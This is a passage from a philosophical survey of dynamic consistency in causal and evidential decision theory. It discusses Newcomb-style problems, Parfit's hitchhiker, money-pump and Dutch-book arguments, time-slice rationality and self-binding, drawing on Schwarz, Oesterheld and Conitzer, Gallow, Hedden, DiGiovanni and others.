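Schwarz thinks causalists can reject the sequential principle and keep the original one. He takes the original principle to rest on the idea that an agent should make the most of her situation, which includes only what she can control now. Suppose the $100 is there, and she is going to take one box and then bet that the predictor was right. If she switched to both boxes, she would still bet the same way afterwards, and her winnings would fall from $125 to $25. If she switched her bet, the boxes would already be chosen, and her winnings would fall to $75. She could get $175 only by changing both choices, and she can't change both at any one time.

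He compares her to a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two people does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. That doesn't mean a player who defects chooses badly, since neither player can choose for the other.

This comparison supports him less than it seems to, because the two players want different things, whereas the agent in Newcomb Insurance wants the largest total payoff at both stages. Schwarz recognizes this. He says one might well expect an agent's plans and acts to agree if her basic desires stay the same, she updates her beliefs in the standard way and she knows that she will choose rationally. He calls a plan choosable if it would be rational for her to settle on it in advance, supposing that she could, and implementable if it would be rational for her to follow it at each choice point. One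 would then expect the choosable plans to be exactly the implementable ones.

To test this, Schwarz imagines that the agent chooses among all four plans at once. If she leans towards taking one box, she will expect to find the $100, so taking both boxes and betting against the predictor will seem best. If she leans towards taking both, she will expect an empty box, so taking one box and betting against the predictor will seem best. No plan is therefore ratifiable, and Schwarz concludes that she should stay undecided between these two. If the predictor can foresee her indecision but not how it will end, his forecast is a guess. Her expected payoff is then $75, the average of the four possible payoffs from those plans.

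When she makes the choices separately, she has additional stable positions to choose from. She can settle on one box and expect $125, or settle on both and expect $25. She can also stay undecided about the boxes and then bet against the predictor, as she would if she were choosing a plan, and expect $75. But under the form of CDT that Schwarz prefers, she should pick the stable position with the highest expected payoff, so she takes one box and bets that the predictor was right. He admits that rational planning and rational acting differ here, since her separate choices add up to a plan that she could not rationally have chosen.

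*More on dynamic consistency in CDT* sharpens the conflict by letting the agent choose her boxes by tossing a fair coin, whose result the predictor cannot foresee. The only choosable plan is then to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong. This plan is worth $125 if the $100 is there and $25 if it isn't, or $75 on average. If she faces the choices one at a time, however, she should still take one box and bet that the predictor was right, and she can expect $125. She therefore does better if she cannot settle both choices in advance, and she should turn down a chance to bind herself that the hitchhiker in the desert would gladly take.

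Schwarz's explanation is that agents who can choose a whole plan tend to be offered worse options. An agent who chooses one act at a time can settle on one box, so the predictor will have filled it. An agent who chooses a whole plan can't rationally settle on one box, so half the time the predictor will have left it empty. If we hold the contents fixed, choosing a plan is never worse. Both agents can expect $125 from a full box, and from an empty one the planner can expect $25 while the other loses $75.

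That explains the figures, but it also shows how much his theory relies on news. He says that one stable position is better than another because it carries better news about the agent's options. CDT is supposed to rank acts without regard to such news. He uses the news only to decide between options that already pass the causal test, but in Newcomb Insurance that is enough to determine what the agent does.

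He also considers a more permissive form of CDT, under which an agent may choose any ratifiable option. Under some technical assumptions, and leaving aside some odd cases, he proves that such an agent can always carry out a plan that she could rationally have chosen. But this version doesn't answer Ahmed. The agent may still take one box and bet that the predictor was right, since each choice is ratifiable when she makes it.

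Under the version that Schwarz prefers, an agent can even abandon a plan halfway through. In his example, she can press either, both or neither of two buttons, one after the other, and a predictor has foreseen what she will do. If he expected her to press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If he expected anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. The only stable plan is to press both. Pressing only the first is unstable, because an agent confident of doing that would expect $15 from pressing neither. She then presses the first button as planned. Nothing else changes, but the $15 is now out of reach, so pressing only the first becomes a stable option. It is worth $12, against $10 for pressing both, so she leaves the second button alone.

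Ahmed's *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (2018) traces such worse sequences to the idea that an agent has a special perspective on the acts she is considering. When a causal agent chooses her boxes in Newcomb Insurance, she ignores what each choice would indicate about the prediction, but when she bets a moment later, she relies on that evidence. Ahmed argues that one can use this shift to construct problems in which a causal agent is certain to lose money, though in Newcomb Insurance she will probably come out ahead.

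### Paying to avoid a bargain

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. A buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted her choice and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy, so he filled both if he expected her to buy neither. The buyer and seller both believe his prediction is 75% likely to be right.

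By the seller's estimate, whichever box she buys has a 25% chance of containing the money, so her purchase has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An evidential agent agrees with him and buys nothing.

A causal agent uses probabilities that stay the same whichever act she is considering. Let p₁ be her probability that the seller expected her to buy the first box, p₂ the second, and p₀ neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. Buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so she buys it. Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

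This is only an expected loss, and causal and evidential theorists disagree partly about what an agent should expect. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for a Dutch book, a set of offers that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them. They add a choice before the sale, because a buyer who could return her box afterwards for a small fee might foresee returning it and not buy it at all. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday, and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday he offers to cancel the sale if she pays him $0.20.

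On Monday, a causal agent treats her choice on Tuesday like any other event she can forecast. She knows that she will buy a box and that it will probably be empty, so she expects to lose $0.25 if the sale goes ahead. She therefore pays $0.20 to avoid the sale. This guarantees a loss, although she could have lost nothing by refusing to pay on Monday and buying nothing on Tuesday.

Paying on Monday makes sense for her, given what she will do on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an agent who followed EDT on Monday and knew she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

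They do not think a change of preference is always a fault. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent can explain hers by the prediction, and an evidential agent can explain hers by looking inside the box. The buyer has no such event to explain her change, because the seller had already made his prediction by Monday. The only difference between the two days is that she forecasts her purchase on Monday and makes the decision on Tuesday.

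The scheme takes very little predictive skill, which answers a causalist who objects that nobody could predict her well enough to run it. A seller who guesses between the two boxes at random is right half the time, and he can profit from any improvement on that by putting slightly more than $2, rather than $3, in the box he expects her not to buy. Suppose he is right 55% of the time and uses $2.10. A causal agent still thinks that one of the boxes is worth at least 0.5 × $2.10 = $1.05, but the box she buys is worth on average 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

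She could toss a coin to make her choice unpredictable, but under CDT she never strictly prefers to. She will consider it only if the two boxes seem equally good, and the seller can prevent that by adding a cent to one of them. He could also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if he sees one, which would make tossing a coin worse than buying nothing.

Schwarz replies in *More troublesome sequential choices* that Oesterheld and Conitzer have chosen the wrong form of CDT. Their buyer uses the probabilities she had before she began to deliberate. He thinks she should choose only what looks best by her probabilities at the moment of choice, when she has some idea what she will do. Then she can't rationally settle on either box, because once she leans towards one she will expect the money to be in the other. She can't settle on buying nothing either, because then she will expect both boxes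 to be full. So she should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, she will make a profit on average, and she has no reason to pay him on Monday.

The reply works only if her indecision ends unpredictably. If the seller can foresee how it will end, Schwarz accepts that she has no stable option on Tuesday. He finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, though he could understand the view that rationality gives no guidance there. If she expects to buy a box anyway, he thinks it is all right to pay the $0.20 to protect herself against a foolish tendency. On this view, CDT avoids leading her into a certain loss only because it no longer permits the purchase she pays to prevent.

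### A swap for $60

J. Dmitri Gallow published a case in 2021 in which the causal agent cannot blame her result on an earlier foolish choice. She takes one of three boxes, A, B or C. She can then keep it or pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box he expects her to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a bill for $100 in the remaining one.

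Suppose she has taken A. If he expected her to keep it, A is empty and B holds $100, so keeping is worth $0 and swapping $40. If he expected her to swap, A holds the bill and B is empty, so keeping is worth −$100 and swapping −$60. Swapping is $40 better either way, so she swaps whatever she believes about her own choice. With a perfect predictor, she ends up with an empty box and loses $60. She could have saved that $60 by taking B at the start and keeping it, whatever was in it. An evidential agent keeps her first box and breaks even.

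The three boxes are alike from her point of view, so she had no better first choice. Swapping is also a stable choice, so it passes the stricter test Schwarz used in his reply to Oesterheld and Conitzer. He agrees that it is odd to pay $60 to exchange whichever box one has just taken.

Gallow himself defends CDT by comparing an agent's selves to separate people, who can ruin a common resource even though each chooses well. Schwarz objects that this cannot happen among people who care only about the common total, and the agent's selves here all want the same total. He prefers to say that the set-up favours evidential agents, as Newcomb's problem does. The predictor puts the bill in the first box if he expects the agent to swap, and leaves that box empty if he expects the agent to keep it.

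That explains why causal agents do worse, but it doesn't remove the conflict between planning and acting. When Schwarz compares the plans, the only stable position is indecision among the three that don't include a swap. An agent could therefore start one of those plans and find that she couldn't rationally finish it. Schwarz says this doesn't worry him, because her first choice was only the way her indecision happened to end, not a rational choice.

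Schwarz and Gallow also disagreed about what counts as news, in comments under Schwarz's earlier post. Schwarz suggested that an agent who learns how her indecision ended has learned something she could not have foreseen, so his consistency principles need not apply. Gallow had assumed that only unexpected information mattered, and an agent always expects to find out which box she has taken. If learning what one has just done counts as relevant news, nearly every series of choices will include some.

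### What does an evidential agent treat as evidence?

EDT does better than CDT in these cases, but it has two versions when an agent makes a series of choices. An evidential agent can treat only her next act as evidence, or her later acts as well. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) defines both versions for an agent who alternates between acting and observing.

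Suppose that she has a history h of past acts and observations, is considering an act a, and has a plan π for everything afterwards. Let e be what she might observe next and u(e) its utility. If she treats only her next act as evidence, the value of the act is

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

where V(h, a, e) is the value of carrying on with the plan after observing e. If she treats her whole plan as evidence, the value is

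V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a, π) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Including π in the probability means that she also supposes that her later acts will be the ones in the plan.

The main example involves a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent has a 50% chance of carrying it. She can see a doctor, which lowers her utility by 4 but ensures that she stays well. If she doesn't go and is healthy, she will meet a kitten. If she doesn't go and is infected, she has a 20% chance of meeting a kitten before she falls ill, and otherwise falls ill at once. Illness lowers her utility by 10, and petting the kitten raises it by 1. An infected person who meets the kitten pets it 80% of the time, and a healthy person 20% of the time.

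Either kind of evidential agent would leave the kitten alone. If she met it, her chance of being infected would be 1 in 21 if she did not pet it and 4 in 9 if she did. So the only question is whether to see the doctor.

Skipping the doctor is no evidence of infection in itself. If she treats only that act as evidence, she has a 40% chance of falling ill at once and a 60% chance of meeting the kitten. Skipping the doctor is then worth

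0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (1/21) × (−10) ≈ −4.29

which is worse than −4, so she goes. If she treats her whole plan as evidence, she also counts the fact that she will not pet a kitten, which suggests that she is healthy. Everitt and colleagues calculate that her chance of falling ill at once drops to 10/31. Skipping the doctor is then worth

(10/31) × (−10) + (21/31) × (1/21) × (−10) ≈ −3.55

and she stays at home.

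The figure of 10/31 depends on a detail of the formal model. The agent makes a second yes-or-no choice even if she has already fallen ill and there is no kitten. That choice affects nothing, but the model gives "no" a probability of one half. Since she plans to say no, the calculation leaves out half the probability of her falling ill at once. Without the second choice in that case, her chance of falling ill at once would be 20/41. Skipping the doctor would then be worth about −5.1, and she would go after all.

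But suppose she treats being the kind of person who would not pet a kitten as evidence, whether or not she ever meets one. That is closer to how Everitt and colleagues describe the agent's reasoning in words. Her chance of infection is then only 20%, skipping the doctor is worth −2, and she stays at home. So an evidential theorist who counts the whole plan as evidence must still say what following a plan means on the branches where it requires nothing.

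Treating a whole plan as evidence doesn't guarantee that an agent will carry it out. Everitt and colleagues consider a Newcomb problem with a 99% accurate predictor, in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. If she treats only her next act as evidence, the plan of looking and then taking one box is worth $500,000, because her decision to look isn't evidence about the prediction. If she treats the whole plan as evidence, the same plan is worth $990,000, as much as taking one box without looking. But in either case she would take both boxes once she had seen the contents, so she can't count on following the plan, and she doesn't look.

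Everitt and colleagues prove that CDT does not divide in this way. A causal agent does not treat the acts she is considering as evidence, so her forecast of what she will observe next is the same whether she supposes one act or a whole plan. This result does not help her in Newcomb Insurance, because her choice of boxes is in the past by the time she bets, and a causal agent does treat past acts as evidence.

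### Choosing whole plans

If choosing one act at a time causes trouble, an obvious remedy is to apply decision theory to whole plans, which requires a way of valuing them. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, use Richard Bradley's extension of Jeffrey's evidential theory, in which an agent can value conditionals, such as "If he drives me home, I pay him", as well as plain acts. A plan can then be represented as such a conditional, and dynamic consistency limits how an agent's valuation of it may change over time.

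Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a causal counterpart, which they call policy-CDT. On Tuesday, the buyer follows the plan she would have committed herself to on Monday if she could. Buying nothing on Tuesday is $0.20 better than paying on Monday to cancel the sale, so she never pays to cancel it and avoids the certain loss of $0.20. But the seller had already made his prediction by Monday, so by her causal calculation the best plan is still to buy one of the boxes, which gives her an expected loss of $0.25.

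It is also unclear when planning should start. Suppose the agent follows the plan she would have favoured before the first decision in a series. She decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. She would have favoured one-boxing on Thursday, before the scan, so she takes one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, the series would have begun on Saturday, and she would have taken both boxes. A causal theorist can hardly accept that a decision about a peppermint makes this difference. Oesterheld and Conitzer also ask what should happen if the buyer's spouse makes Monday's decision. The spouses share a bank account, have the same beliefs and follow the same theory, but the two choices no longer belong to one agent's plan.

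Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, discusses a different sequential problem, which Jack Spencer had used to show that standard CDT violates his Guaranteed Principle. Rothfus blames the violation on the fact that causalists value present and future acts differently. He describes a version of CDT that assigns value to both in the same way and satisfies the principle in Spencer's problem, but he also shows that doing so is not enough to satisfy the principle in every case.

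CDT and EDT may not be the only decision theories with this problem. Critics who call them dynamically inconsistent make certain assumptions about what agents believe. Rothfus (2024) argues in *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* that, under the same assumptions, any decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is open to a similar charge. A theorist would then have to give up one of the postulates, reject the assumptions about belief, or accept that a rational agent can be dynamically inconsistent.

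## Should the self that is choosing have the last word?

A defender of present-privileged rules can accept that a rational agent may be dynamically inconsistent and deny that this is a fault. Dynamic consistency is a relation between what an agent plans at one time and what she does at another. We don't think people irrational for failing to carry out their neighbours' plans. If an agent's later self is related to her earlier self much as one neighbour is to another, her inconsistency is only a disagreement between two deciders.

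### Selves as other people

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that, when we assess someone's rationality, the relation between two time-slices of one person is not importantly different from that between time-slices of two people. It follows that what you ought to believe today does not directly depend on what you believed yesterday, and that you should treat knowledge of your own past opinions like knowledge of anyone else's. Your old diary may be excellent evidence, as a well-informed stranger's diary would be, but having once held the beliefs it records doesn't by itself require you to keep them.

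Hedden argues for the thesis partly from puzzles about personal identity. *A Reply to the Synchronist* (Podgorski 2016) summarizes Hedden's main example, modelled on Parfit's. A teletransporter destroys a woman's body and makes two copies of her, Lefty and Righty, in different cities. It is unclear whether she survives as Lefty, as Righty, as both or as neither. We can still say what Lefty ought to believe, because that depends on the evidence Lefty has now. Under a rule that tied Lefty's beliefs to those she herself held yesterday, we would have to settle her identity first. The same argument applies to plans. If the woman had resolved to sell her house, and people ought to carry out their own earlier plans, we couldn't say what Lefty should do about the house until we knew whether the plan was hers.

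One might reply that what matters is psychological continuity, which both duplicates have with the original woman. Hedden answers that such continuity comes in degrees, and it is hard to see how a requirement to keep one's beliefs in line with earlier ones could also vary by degree. He also thinks defenders of the reply would have to explain why this relation, among all those between time-slices, should matter to rationality.

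Hedden's other argument rests on internalism, the view that what it is rational for someone to do depends on her own perspective. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) borrows an example from Bernard Williams in which a thirsty man reaches for a glass of petrol, believing it is gin. In one sense he ought not to, but he isn't irrational, because reaching for the glass makes sense given what he believes and wants. Hedden holds that a person's perspective consists of her present mental states, so a requirement of rationality must be one that she can satisfy now, whatever her past and future selves do.

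This fits a natural thought about the hitchhiker. Once she is home, she knows she is safe. If she pays because paying was a good plan when she didn't know whether anyone would rescue her, she seems to be acting as though she still didn't know.

### The Russian nobleman

Hedden uses the term "diachronic tragedy" for cases in which an agent's preferences lead her to perform each act in a series that she can foresee is worse, by her own standards, than another series she could have performed. In one of his examples, which comes from Parfit, a Russian nobleman of twenty is a fervent leftist but knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent rightist. At sixty he will inherit $100,000. He can sign a contract now that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at sixty he will be able to give the other $50,000 to right-wing causes. At twenty he prefers to sign, whatever he will do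 later, and at sixty he will prefer to give to the right, whatever he did earlier. At both ages he thinks that the two gifts would cancel out, and he would rather make neither than both. But if he follows his preferences each time, he will make both and give away the whole inheritance.

An agent whose tastes stay the same can suffer in a similar way. Suppose a woman prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple. She has one of each and gets three offers to swap a pie for one she likes better, at ten cents a swap. She accepts all three and ends up with the pies she started with and thirty cents less.

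Philosophers often conclude that such preferences must be irrational. Hedden reconstructs their reasoning as follows. The nobleman ought to sign, and he ought to give to the right at sixty, but he ought not to do both. Whatever he does, then, he does something he ought not to do, and a rational agent can't be in that position.

Hedden replies that a series of acts is not something an agent ought or ought not to do, because it is not one of her options. Suppose a hiker reaches a swollen creek that she could ford, though she doubts it. We wouldn't call her irrational for looking for another crossing. Now suppose a second hiker has the same beliefs and desires but would be swept away if she tried to cross. It would be odd if rationality required the first to cross and the second to go home, since neither can tell which of them she is. Hedden concludes that an agent's options at a given moment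 are just the decisions she can make then. Rationality can therefore require her to decide on a series of acts, but not to perform it.

We must therefore look at what the nobleman decided each time. If he believes at twenty that he will carry out whatever he decides now, he should decide to give to the left and never to the right. But suppose he makes this decision and then, contrary to what he expected, reconsiders it at sixty. Given his new politics, he should now give to the right. He loses the money because he was wrong about his own steadfastness, but neither decision was irrational. Nor would either be irrational if he had known all along that he could not control his older self.

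Hedden's treatment of diachronic tragedies also applies to the hitchhiker, although her case is not strictly one, since she has only one choice that matters. She should decide to pay when she is in the desert, if she believes that she would carry out the decision, and decide to keep her money once she is home, if she reconsiders. Neither decision is irrational, even if the driver foresees the second and leaves her in the desert.

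None of this makes every preference rational. Hedden suggests that the pie-lover may still be irrational, because she can't have more reason to want apple than blueberry, blueberry than cherry, and cherry than apple. But he thinks any fault must lie in her preferences themselves, and that her losses are at most a symptom of it.

Hedden defends present-privileged rules against the charge that they lead to bad sequences, but his arguments don't rule out an earlier-privileged rule. Internalism restricts an agent to what is in her mind now, but the hitchhiker at home can have in mind which plan was best at midnight. Doody (2019) points out in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* that a rule to follow the plans you now believe you made yesterday refers only to your present state of mind. Even if all the hitchhiker's options are present decisions, deciding to pay is one of them, and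 she still needs to know whether to rank it by its results from now on or by its place in the best plan.

### Two deciders and an open box

Anthony DiGiovanni argues in a blog post that she should rank it by how things look to her now. He treats an agent's earlier and later selves as two decision-makers who mostly share the same values but have different evidence, and he sees no standpoint that both must accept as correct. The later self decides only the later act. If the two acts together bring a loss that another pair would have avoided, two deciders caused it, and neither could entirely control it.

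DiGiovanni tests this on an open Newcomb problem. Suppose an agent resolves in advance to take only one box, and later sees $1 million in that box and $1,000 in the other. He agrees that her earlier self should, if possible, bind her later self to take one box. But he holds that an intention neither binds her later self nor obliges her to follow through, just as my endorsing a social norm does not oblige other people to observe it.

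DiGiovanni argues that this still leaves ordinary action possible, even though some time always passes between forming an intention and carrying it out. In nearly all cases, either nothing relevant to the agent's beliefs has changed in the meantime, or the earlier decision already determines what she does. In front of the open boxes, however, she has new information and still has a choice to make.

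DiGiovanni's answer doesn't cover every case. The buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example learns nothing relevant between Monday and Tuesday and still has a choice on Tuesday, yet under CDT she would pay on Monday to avoid a purchase that she would make on Tuesday. DiGiovanni can still say that each day's self decides only that day's act, but he can't base this on a difference in evidence between the two selves.

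DiGiovanni also considers the objection that people often get their future selves to do unwelcome things. Someone who drags himself to the gym will usually exercise once he is there, and someone who promises to keep a friend's secret will usually keep it even if he could get away with telling. DiGiovanni replies that in such cases the later self has come to prefer the act. At the gym, it is easier to work out than to go home, and the person who made the promise has a conscience that makes him not want to tell. DiGiovanni struggles to imagine making himself care so much about one-boxing that, with both boxes open in front of him, he would feel worse about taking both than about taking one.

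Two further objections appeal to what the later self wants. The first is that she shares her earlier self's values, so she too wants the million. DiGiovanni agrees, but points out that she is already certain what the box contains, and nothing she does can make the million more likely to be there. The second is that she is really choosing a policy for all problems of this kind, and one-boxing is the policy that makes the most money. He replies that one-boxing makes the most money only according to the probabilities of someone who doesn't yet know what is in the box. Insisting that she use those probabilities assumes updateless decision theory, on which an agent follows the policy that was best before she got her information.

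This reply reveals that he is making an assumption too. He says he sees no independent reason to measure success from any perspective other than the agent's own. But the hitchhiker's perspective at midnight was also her own, in the ordinary sense. It belongs to somebody else only if we already accept that her selves count as different deciders, so the argument can't persuade someone who doubts that.

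DiGiovanni accepts that an agent might benefit from convincing her later self that one-boxing is rational, even though he thinks it isn't. But he worries that people overestimate what their intentions achieve. Someone who gives up the $1,000 out of loyalty to an intention she could have dropped may be doing so for a commitment she never really had.

### Alice, Bob and Clare

The coin toss, in which an agent can win $2 on heads only if she would have paid $1 on tails, shows most clearly what changes when we divide one agent into several. In the version of *You're Not One "You"* with three people, Alice accepts the bet on behalf of Bob, who would collect, and Clare, who would pay. Each of them corresponds to one of the single agent's selves:

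| Person | Corresponding self | Value if Clare would pay | Value if Clare would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Before the toss | +$0.50 on average | $0 |
| Bob | After heads | +$2 | $0 |
| Clare | After tails | −$1 | $0 |

A single agent who accepts the bet and refuses to pay on tails seems to defeat her own purpose, since she wanted the plan worth fifty cents and has made sure of getting nothing. But none of the three people has defeated her own purpose. Alice wants Clare to pay, but the decision is Clare's, and she doesn't want to.

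The division also explains why an agent might pay to bind herself to do something she could simply do, which otherwise looks foolish. If Alice paid a lawyer to draw up a contract that held Clare to the dollar, we would think it a normal way to deal with someone whose interests differ from her own. The post concludes that decision theory doesn't determine which of the three the choice should serve, and that comparing the rules' winnings can't settle this without circularity, because we must first decide whose winnings to count.

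The post applies the same treatment to Parfit's Hitchhiker, but the comparison is less close there. Clare gets nothing from the bet either way, whereas the hitchhiker at home has been rescued because the driver expected her to pay. If her midnight self were another person who had struck a bargain on her behalf, many people would say that she owed the driver his money. But that reason rests on fairness, which she doesn't care about, so it can't motivate her to pay under a present-privileged rule.

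### The power to bind oneself

A present-privileged agent often has good reason to restrict her later choices. If the hitchhiker could bind herself before the driver made up his mind, doing so would be worth up to $799,100 to her. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom DiGiovanni quotes, finds it absurd that in the desert she would gladly rig a bomb to blow off her arm in the city unless she pays, when she could just pay without the bomb.

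DiGiovanni answers with a comparison in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. Nobody would ask why she refuses. The comparison shows that someone can care deeply about a rescue without having any reason to pay for it afterwards. But it leaves out the driver's prediction. If he brought you home only because he foresaw that your mother would burn the money, anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay will probably think your mother should burn it.

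Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne gave the best-known account of binding in 2004. In one of their cases, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices. He offers them to a woman one by one, at shorter and shorter intervals, so that she gets through all the offers in a finite time. She goes to Hell if she eats infinitely many slices and to Heaven otherwise. Her first priority is to reach Heaven, and her second is to eat as much apple as she can. No single slice can make the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she is always better off eating the one in front of her. She eats them all and goes to Hell. If she could bind herself in advance to stop after a thousand slices, she would eat those and still go to Heaven.

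They concluded from such cases that a rational agent may suffer because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. On this account, a hitchhiker who follows causal or evidential decision theory reasons perfectly well but lacks the useful power to bind herself.

Greene agrees that the power would be useful but denies that its absence explains her trouble. He asks us to imagine that she could instead charm people into doing what she wants. She could then persuade the driver to take her home whatever he predicted, and she would do as well as anyone. By the same reasoning, we could blame her trouble on her lack of charm, or of any other power that would have got her out of the desert. Greene thinks the driver leaves her behind simply because of what she is going to do. The driver doesn't care whether she can bind herself or would reach her decision rationally. If she expected to feel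 terrible guilt for not paying, she could pay on ordinary present-privileged grounds, and he would probably rescue her.

One might object that binding differs from charm because controlling one's own future conduct looks like part of being rational, while being charming does not. Hedden notes that diachronic tragedy could be taken to show that rationality requires the ability to bind oneself, and he cites Michael Bratman and Christine Korsgaard among philosophers whose work might support this. But this view would not help Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, because it implies that the hitchhiker who can't bind herself is suffering for a kind of irrationality.

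Greene's reply shows that a defender of present-privileged rules can't blame her bad outcome on a power she lacks. The defender can still deny that she should pay, but has to say that she does badly because of a rational choice.

### Can an instant decide anything?

Hedden's account treats the time-slice as what is rational or irrational, but a time-slice seems too short-lived to do much. A review of his later book, *Reasons without Persons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a student who wants a bachelor's degree. She has to choose a subject and complete the courses, which takes years and some stability of purpose. Andreou discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's stronger claim that someone may be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it.

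Podgorski explains how that could be so by comparing Hedden's argument to Zeno's. Zeno argued that a flying arrow never moves, because at each instant it occupies a space equal to itself. His mistake was to assume that whatever doesn't happen at an instant doesn't happen at all. Podgorski thinks Hedden makes the same mistake about rationality. Even if an agent's mental state at each moment determines what she ought to believe at that moment, we can still ask whether she is reasoning well, and reasoning takes time.

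He supports this with an odd example. One woman gets some evidence and reasons her way to a new belief. A second woman gets the same evidence and starts the same reasoning, but halfway through, lightning strikes her and she forgets it all. Lightning also strikes a third woman and happens to leave her brain exactly as if she were halfway through that reasoning, which she then completes. Between them, the second and third women go through the same sequence of mental states as the first, but only the first forms a belief in response to her evidence. So the relation between the stages of one person's thinking seems to matter to rationality, contrary to Hedden's thesis.

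A time-slice theorist could accept standards for reasoning but say they derive from standards for single moments. Reasoning would then be good if it tends to lead people to beliefs that their evidence supports. Even without that reply, the objection may not count against present-privileged rules. Suppose the hitchhiker spends five minutes at her front door thinking about whether to pay. All five minutes come after the rescue, and she still finds that keeping the money is better. A theorist can give the last word to a short period of deliberation instead of the instant of choice.

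Some philosophers worry that a person who carries out yesterday's decision without reconsidering it is taking orders from her past self. In *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, Nefsky and Tenenbaum think this worry confuses two pictures of agency. If I decide at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch, and at noon I buy one without thinking about it again, I have acted on my own decision. This is no different from walking to the library, which also takes time and requires my intention to last until I arrive.

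This removes one reason for distrusting earlier plans. A hitchhiker who decides at midnight to pay, and pays in the morning without reconsidering, is not obeying a stranger. But this gives her no reason to pay if she does reconsider. Nefsky and Tenenbaum hold that someone who has changed her mind and acts on her earlier view anyway is not acting autonomously, and is at best acting against her own judgment. They allow that a person may sensibly refuse to reconsider when she knows that temptation would distort her thinking, as when she has a quilt to finish and her cousin invites her to karaoke. But nothing distorts the hitchhiker's thinking, and her calculations are correct.

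### The wish for a good story

People do not usually treat their past selves as strangers. Suppose you pay a nickel to swap your banana for an apple, then another nickel to swap it back. You look foolish, even if you preferred the apple the first time and the banana the second. Doody asks why this should seem irrational if no requirements of rationality govern conduct over time. His answer is that people have a standing desire to be able to tell a flattering and plausible story about themselves. Others need to know whether we would make good partners, and they have to judge mostly by our conduct. Someone who changes her mind without warning, or who keeps losing bets, looks like a poor partner. Doody speculates that social evolution has therefore led people to want a good story for its own sake, much as they want sweet things whether or not they contain sugar.

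He illustrates the desire with two game shows. In one, a contestant must put a $50 voucher into either a box that holds a beach holiday or a box that holds a skiing holiday. She slightly prefers the beach and puts the voucher there. A moment later she has to choose a box, finds that she now prefers to ski, and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher. She seems irrational, even though her first choice was reasonable as long as she thought it at least 50% likely that her preference would last, and her second choice gave her the holiday she wanted.

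In the other show, the prizes are a ranch holiday and a cruise, and everyone knows there is a five-in-six chance that the ranch holiday is in the second box. The contestant prefers the ranch and puts the voucher in the second box. The ranch turns out to be in the first box, so she takes that box and loses the voucher. She too ends up with $50 less than she could have had, but we just think she was unlucky.

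Doody thinks the difference is that only the first contestant could have hidden her mistake. If she had taken the beach holiday with the voucher, nobody would have known that she had changed her mind. In the second contestant's case, everyone could see where the prizes were. So if the first contestant cares enough about her story, she has a reason to take the beach holiday, and it is irrational to ignore it. The apparent requirement to stick to earlier choices is a requirement to act on all one's present desires, including the desire for a good story.

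Doody's account also has to explain why we sometimes forgive people for changing course. In an example from Sartre, a young man joins the army to fight the Nazis, completes his training, then goes home to care for his sick mother. He could have hidden his change of heart by staying in the army, but we don't think he was irrational to leave. Doody replies that so much is at stake that being able to tell a flattering story about oneself should hardly count. Doody adds that months have passed since the young man enlisted, and that such a choice can change what sort of person he is and whose good opinion he wants.

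A defender of present-privileged rules can thus explain why abandoning a plan often seems foolish without conceding that plans have any authority of their own. This explanation doesn't apply to the hitchhiker as Greene describes her, because she cares only about getting home and keeping her money. Doody recognizes that agents like her can also seem irrational, but doubts that we should fully trust our intuitions about them. A real woman in her position might well want to think of herself as someone who keeps her word. If that is worth more than $1,000 to her, she will pay, and the driver will probably have foreseen this and brought her home. If it is worth less, she will keep the money, however much she stood to gain at midnight from being someone who would pay.

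## Should an earlier plan have the last word?

If a hitchhiker pays because she likes to think of herself as someone who keeps her word, she is still acting on what she wants in the morning. Greene's hitchhiker wants only to be home and to keep her money. Some philosophers think that she too has a reason to pay, because paying was part of the plan that was best earlier. But it is hard to say which earlier moment counts, since she may have made no plan at all and different plans can be best at different moments.

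### Gauthier's proposal and resolute choice

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier held that a disposition, meaning a settled way of making decisions, is rational if and only if someone who holds it can expect his choices to bring him at least as much utility as he would get by holding any other (quoted in Greene 2018, *Success-First Decision Theories*). Gauthier added that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it when the time comes. On this view, the hitchhiker should pay because she would do best to be disposed to pay.

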